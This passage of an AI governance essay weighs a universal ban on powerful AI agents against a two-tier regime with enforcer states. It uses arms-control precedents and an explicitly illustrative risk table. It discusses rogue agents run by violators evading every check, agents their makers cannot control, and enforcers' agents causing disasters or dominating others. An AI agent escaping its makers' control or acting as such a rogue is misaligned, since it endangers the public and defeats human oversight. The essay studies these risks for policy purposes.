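In the apparent exceptions, the restricted weapons had a substitute or were not much use. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" next to the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither superpower had much need of them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew after the technology started to look workable.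 The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to fit too, since gas is much less effective against troops with masks and protective suits, and the great powers had better weapons.

The finding should worry supporters of a ban, but it need not always hold. It rests on few cases, and analysts decide afterwards what counts as "powerful" or as a "substitute". An analyst who looks hard enough can find a substitute for almost any weapon a country has given up.

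AI services could replace agents in much of what governments and companies do, including defences that people have approved in advance. They are a weaker substitute when a machine, such as a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, has to improvise without contact with its commanders. Services would at best be almost as good as agents, whereas nuclear weapons did the job of biological weapons better.

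If both sides obey the ban, neither faces an opponent with agents, so a small disadvantage from relying on services doesn't matter. Generals would worry about fighting with services against a rival that had secretly kept its agents. A country could accept that risk if the agents would win only slightly more often. But if they would win easily, services are not a real substitute, and the historical pattern suggests that the great powers would refuse to sign or would cheat. The MIRI draft could widen the gap, because its training limits would also slow improvement in the general models behind many services.

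Emery-Xu and colleagues add that biological weapons were easier to give up because they could harm the side that used them. An agent that its makers can't control has the same defect to a much greater degree. A government might therefore give up agents without a substitute if it believed that its own agents threatened it at least as much as its rival's did. That belief is not yet common among the people who would have to sign a ban. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk. If researchers learned to control powerful agents, this reason for giving them up would disappear, along with much of the reason for a ban.

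### When one violator succeeds

If somebody evaded every check and got a powerful rogue agent running, the enforcers in a two-tier regime could send their own agents after it the same day. Under a ban, governments would have security services, armed forces and the power to shut down networks and electricity. They could also build agents in the data centres they had been monitoring, but that would take months. This difference in speed is the strongest argument for an enforcer tier, though nobody knows whether the enforcers' agents would win.

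Equal limits could also increase the number of potential violators. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap may keep many competitors just below it, each tempted to exceed it. Gan's model supports this warning, because the country behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader.

But the enforcers' agents would be a constant danger, even if no violator ever appeared. Some made-up figures can illustrate how the two risks compare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a violator gets a rogue agent running. Ordinary means stop half of these agents before they cause a disaster, and enforcers with agents stop 90%. The first table row assumes two enforcers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster themselves.

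| Assumption | 20-year risk under a ban | 20-year risk with two enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Each enforcer has a 1% yearly accident risk | 18% | 36% |
| Each enforcer has a 0.1% yearly accident risk | 18% | 8% |
| 1% accident risk, and violators succeed twice as often under a ban | 33% | 36% |

With these figures, enforcers make the world safer only if each has a yearly accident risk below 0.4%. In general, the extra rogues they stop have to outnumber the disasters they cause. The comparison leaves out the chance that enforcers use their agents to dominate others, and including it would favour a ban. The comparison also assumes that the great powers would obey a ban as readily as a regime that gave them agents, which favours the ban, perhaps unfairly.

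Ordinary means of enforcement have a reasonable chance of working against a company or a small state that depends on imported chips. But if the violator is the United States or China, bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war under either regime. An enforcer tier would make it easier for either country to prepare a breakout, because both would already have agents, trained staff and legal sites to run them.

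Violations would also be harder to recognise under a two-tier regime than under a universal ban. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that rules separating acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing are less likely to catch a violation in time than a flat prohibition on computing above a set amount. Under a ban, an inspector who found a newly trained model above the limit would have found a violation, unless the developer had an exemption. Under a two-tier regime, the inspector would have to prove that the model was stronger than the holder's licence allowed, and the holder could argue that it was only for enforcement.
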